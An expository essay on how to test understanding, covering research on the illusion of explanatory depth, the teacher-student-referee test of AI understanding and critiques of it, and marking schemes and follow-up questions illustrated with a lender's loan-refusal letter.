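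Being able to explain something therefore doesn't seem necessary for understanding it, at least when it is something people can watch or handle. The adviser who can fix loan applications but can't give a reason when asked is a plausible example. Failing to explain is stronger evidence of not understanding when someone learned everything she knows about the subject from a letter. She received the information in sentences, so if she can't produce even one sentence about it, she probably didn't take it in.

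### Confidence before and after explaining

Many people think they could explain how a zipper works until somebody asks them to. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, their procedure went like this:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
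2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of the items work.
4. They answered a question that required an understanding of the mechanism.
5. They read an expert's explanation.
6. They rated their understanding again.

Rozenblit and Keil used several variations of this procedure and found that people rated their understanding lower after writing explanations than before. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots or how to cook pasta.

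Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) later found the same drop for devices in three studies with a total of 607 participants, reported in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*. They also tested whether power makes the illusion worse. Power increased people's confidence in general but had only a small effect on the illusion.

In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) repeated the procedure with 240 people, who rated their understanding of six devices, including a zipper, a speedometer and a helicopter, and then tried to explain one of them. Participants then rated all six again, whereas earlier researchers had usually asked only about the device the person had explained. Ratings fell for that device but also for the others, which makes the drop harder to interpret. For example, people thought they knew less about speedometers after trying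 to explain how a piano makes a sound.

In a second experiment, Meyers and colleagues had some participants copy out a description of a room instead of giving an explanation. They also lowered their ratings of the devices, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The drop was about twice as large, though still small, among people who had explained something. The difference between the copiers and people re-rating the device they had explained was barely significant, and only on a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in the predicted direction. A third experiment added snow, earthquakes, trade with China and immigration to the list, and explaining one thing again lowered people's ratings of unrelated ones.

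The illusion also seems to affect people who read explanations of AI systems. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Michael Chromik and colleagues (2021) studied 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 online workers, none of them technical experts. Participants received explanations showing how much each input contributed to a single prediction, and had to work out how the model behaved overall. They felt they understood the model less well after the researchers tested their understanding. A reader of the lender's letter is in a similar position, because the letter explains one refusal and she has to guess the rest of the rule.

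Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, ran two studies of 48 children each and found that second and fourth graders also overestimated how well they understood devices.

### What a drop in confidence is evidence of

The drop is usually taken to show that explaining something exposes gaps in a person's knowledge of it, but explaining how snow forms doesn't expose gaps in a person's knowledge of zippers. Meyers and colleagues suggest that failing at one explanation may make people doubt their knowledge of other things, or that the illusion may just be general overconfidence. To help show how far the effect extends, they propose having people explain a procedure, such as how to make chocolate chip cookies, since earlier researchers found that people don't lower their ratings after explaining procedures.

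People may also change their minds about what the researchers are asking. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, considered whether ambiguous instructions led people to rate their knowledge of what a device does, when the researchers meant how it works. "How does this work?" is an ambiguous question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks it while trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker, and who wants instructions rather than an explanation of radio waves.

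An applicant might rate her understanding of the lender's model at 6 because she knows how to get a loan from it, then at 3 because she can't say how it reaches a decision. Both ratings could be accurate, but misreading the question probably doesn't fully explain the drop. In their second experiment, Meyers and colleagues told participants from the start to consider whether they could explain how the device works, and ratings still fell.

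The drop measures a change in confidence, not how much a person understands. If one reader's rating falls from 6 to 3 and another's stays at 3, the first was more overconfident by her own later standard, but the two may understand the model equally well. The first reader understands no less than she did ten minutes earlier, and she may understand more, because explaining material often helps people learn it better than reading it twice does.

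We can't assume that the second rating is accurate either. The adviser would probably lower her rating after going blank, though she could still fix applications as well as ever. To find out which rating is more accurate, a tester needs an independent measure, such as the question about the mechanism in the fourth step of Rozenblit and Keil's procedure.

Ylikoski, in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), argues that we should take seriously the possibility that scientists also overestimate their understanding. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that this illusion may arise partly because people treat information they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system as their own knowledge, and predicts that the illusion will grow as access becomes easier. Testers therefore have a practical reason to ask for an explanation before anyone looks anything up.

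### A teacher, a student and a referee

Mario Krenn and colleagues proposed in 2022 that an AI system has gained scientific understanding if it can pass that understanding on to a human expert. In their test, which Barman and colleagues quote, a human or AI teacher explains a theory and its characteristic consequences to a human student. A human referee then questions the teacher and the student separately. If the referee can't distinguish the quality of their "non-trivial explanations in various contexts", Krenn and colleagues conclude that the teacher understands.

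Barman and colleagues call the test valuable but raise three objections:

1. It confuses understanding with the ability to teach. If the student is a poor learner, her explanations will be worse than the teacher's, and the teacher will fail however well it understands.
2. Two explanations can be equally bad. If teacher and student are both wrong in the same way, the referee can't tell them apart, and the teacher passes.
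3. The instructions are vague. They don't settle which contexts to use or what makes an explanation good, so the result may depend on who the referee is.

The loan model illustrates the second objection. A teacher who wrongly thinks the model refuses every debt above 15 can teach this to a student in a minute, and the referee will then hear the same mistake from both. A referee who knew the true rule could insist on correct explanations, but no referee can do this when an AI system has discovered something that no person yet knows, which is where the test would be most useful.

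The version Barman and colleagues prefer has no referee. The student takes a test, learns from the teacher, and takes a second test on the same material with different questions. The rise in her score indicates how well the teacher conveyed the subject. The teacher takes a separate test of its own understanding, so a slow student no longer makes a knowledgeable teacher look ignorant.

Changing the questions prevents the student from answering from memory, but the second test may then be easier than the first. To account for this, the tester could give half the students the tests in the opposite order. Having some students take both tests without any teaching would also help, since people can learn from a test.

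The student's score can rise even if what the teacher taught her is false. Suppose she starts with the shortcut about debts above 15, and the teacher convinces her of a false rule, that income minus debt must be at least 35. If both tests draw their questions at random from the 150 used earlier to compare these two rules, her average score will rise from 77 to 90 per cent. The teacher would also average 90 per cent, so the tester would know that something was wrong but might not know what. Asking either of them to explain the rule would reveal the mistake.

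### Two ways to mark the same answers

Suppose the lender sends our applicant a fuller letter. It says that her debt was too high, that the model subtracts twice the debt from the income and requires the result to be at least 20, and that she must also have held her job for two years. Two readers explain the refusal. The first writes, "The debt was too high." The second writes, "The debt was too high, because each extra thousand of debt must be matched by two of income."

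A marker who works from the wording of the letter's main reason might give one mark for mentioning the debt and one for saying that it was too high. Both readers would then get full marks. Requiring them to use their own words wouldn't change much, since the first reader could write "she owed more than they allow" just by grasping what the sentence means. In Newman's terms, that reader doesn't need a situation model of how debt and income work together.

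A better scheme gives marks for what the refusal depended on.

| What the answer conveys | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
| More debt counts against an applicant | 1 | 1 |
| More income counts in her favour | 0 | 1 |
| One unit of debt cancels two of income | 0 | 1 |
| The result must be at least 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The two-year requirement isn't in the table because the readers were explaining this refusal, and our applicant had been in her job for five years. If the tester had asked how the model makes decisions in general, the scheme would need a fifth row for that requirement. The same letter therefore needs one scheme for understanding-why and another for objectual understanding.

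The marker should accept any wording that conveys the dependence. Someone who writes "if you earn 50 you can owe 15, and if you earn 60 you can owe 20" has given the rate at which income makes up for debt, even though she never mentions doubling. The marker should also record false claims separately, as with the arrows on a map.

Even with this scheme, the score depends on the marker. Suppose a third reader writes, "She owed too much for what she earns." One marker may give her the mark for income, while another may treat "for what she earns" as a figure of speech. A marker who knows the rule well may even credit her with knowing the rate. Sample answers for each row would help, as would having two people mark every answer independently. Neither should know which version of the letter the reader received, because markers who expect one version to work better may mark its readers more generously.

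More careful marking can't make up for what the reader left out or show where her words came from. She may write little because she dislikes writing or assumes the marker already knows about income. She may also have a good memory for phrases. If the letter had contained the words "each extra thousand of debt must be matched by two of income", the second reader could have earned her three marks by reciting them. Language models have the same weakness in a more extreme form, since they can define a concept correctly and then misuse it.

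### Asking a second question

Follow-up questions can show whether someone who gave a short answer understands more than they said, or whether someone who gave a good answer understands less than it suggests. The tester might ask what income our applicant would have needed with her debt of 18 (the answer is 56), and then ask for the highest debt the model would accept at an income of 80 (30). The table shows how four people might do.

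| Person | Explanation | Marks (of 4) | Income needed | Highest debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the letter | "The debt was too high" | 1 | doesn't know | 15 |
| Says little | "The debt was too high" | 1 | 56 | 30 |
| Recites a phrase | "Each extra thousand of debt must be matched by two of income" | 3 | doesn't know | doesn't know |
| Adviser | none | 0 | 56 | 30 |

The first two people gave the same explanation, but only the second can use the rule. The third person has the highest mark for explaining but answers neither follow-up question correctly, while the adviser has the lowest mark and answers both correctly. A tester who stopped after the explanations would have wrongly ranked the third person above the adviser.

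The wording of a follow-up question can give away part of the answer. "Would a higher income have helped?" points the reader to income, whereas "Too high compared with what?" prompts her to say more without suggesting what. It makes sense to begin with open questions and record those answers separately from the answers to specific ones. All interviewers should use the same list of questions. Otherwise, a patient interviewer will get better explanations than a hurried one from people who understand equally well.

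For people with tacit understanding, the follow-up need not be verbal. The tester could put a failing application on the screen and ask the adviser to make the smallest change to the debt that would get it approved. This could show that she knows how debt and income trade off. But she would still have failed to explain the refusal, which should matter to a lender choosing someone to answer complaints, so the tester should report both results.

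Readers can also learn from the follow-up questions. Someone who has never thought about how income offsets debt may work it out when the tester asks about an income of 80, so her later answers may reflect more than she understood when she finished reading the letter. Asking for predictions first doesn't avoid the problem, because making them may improve her explanation. To compare two letters, the tester can give half the readers of each letter the predictions first and the other half the explanation first, then compare only the first task each person did, since the test hadn't yet taught them anything.
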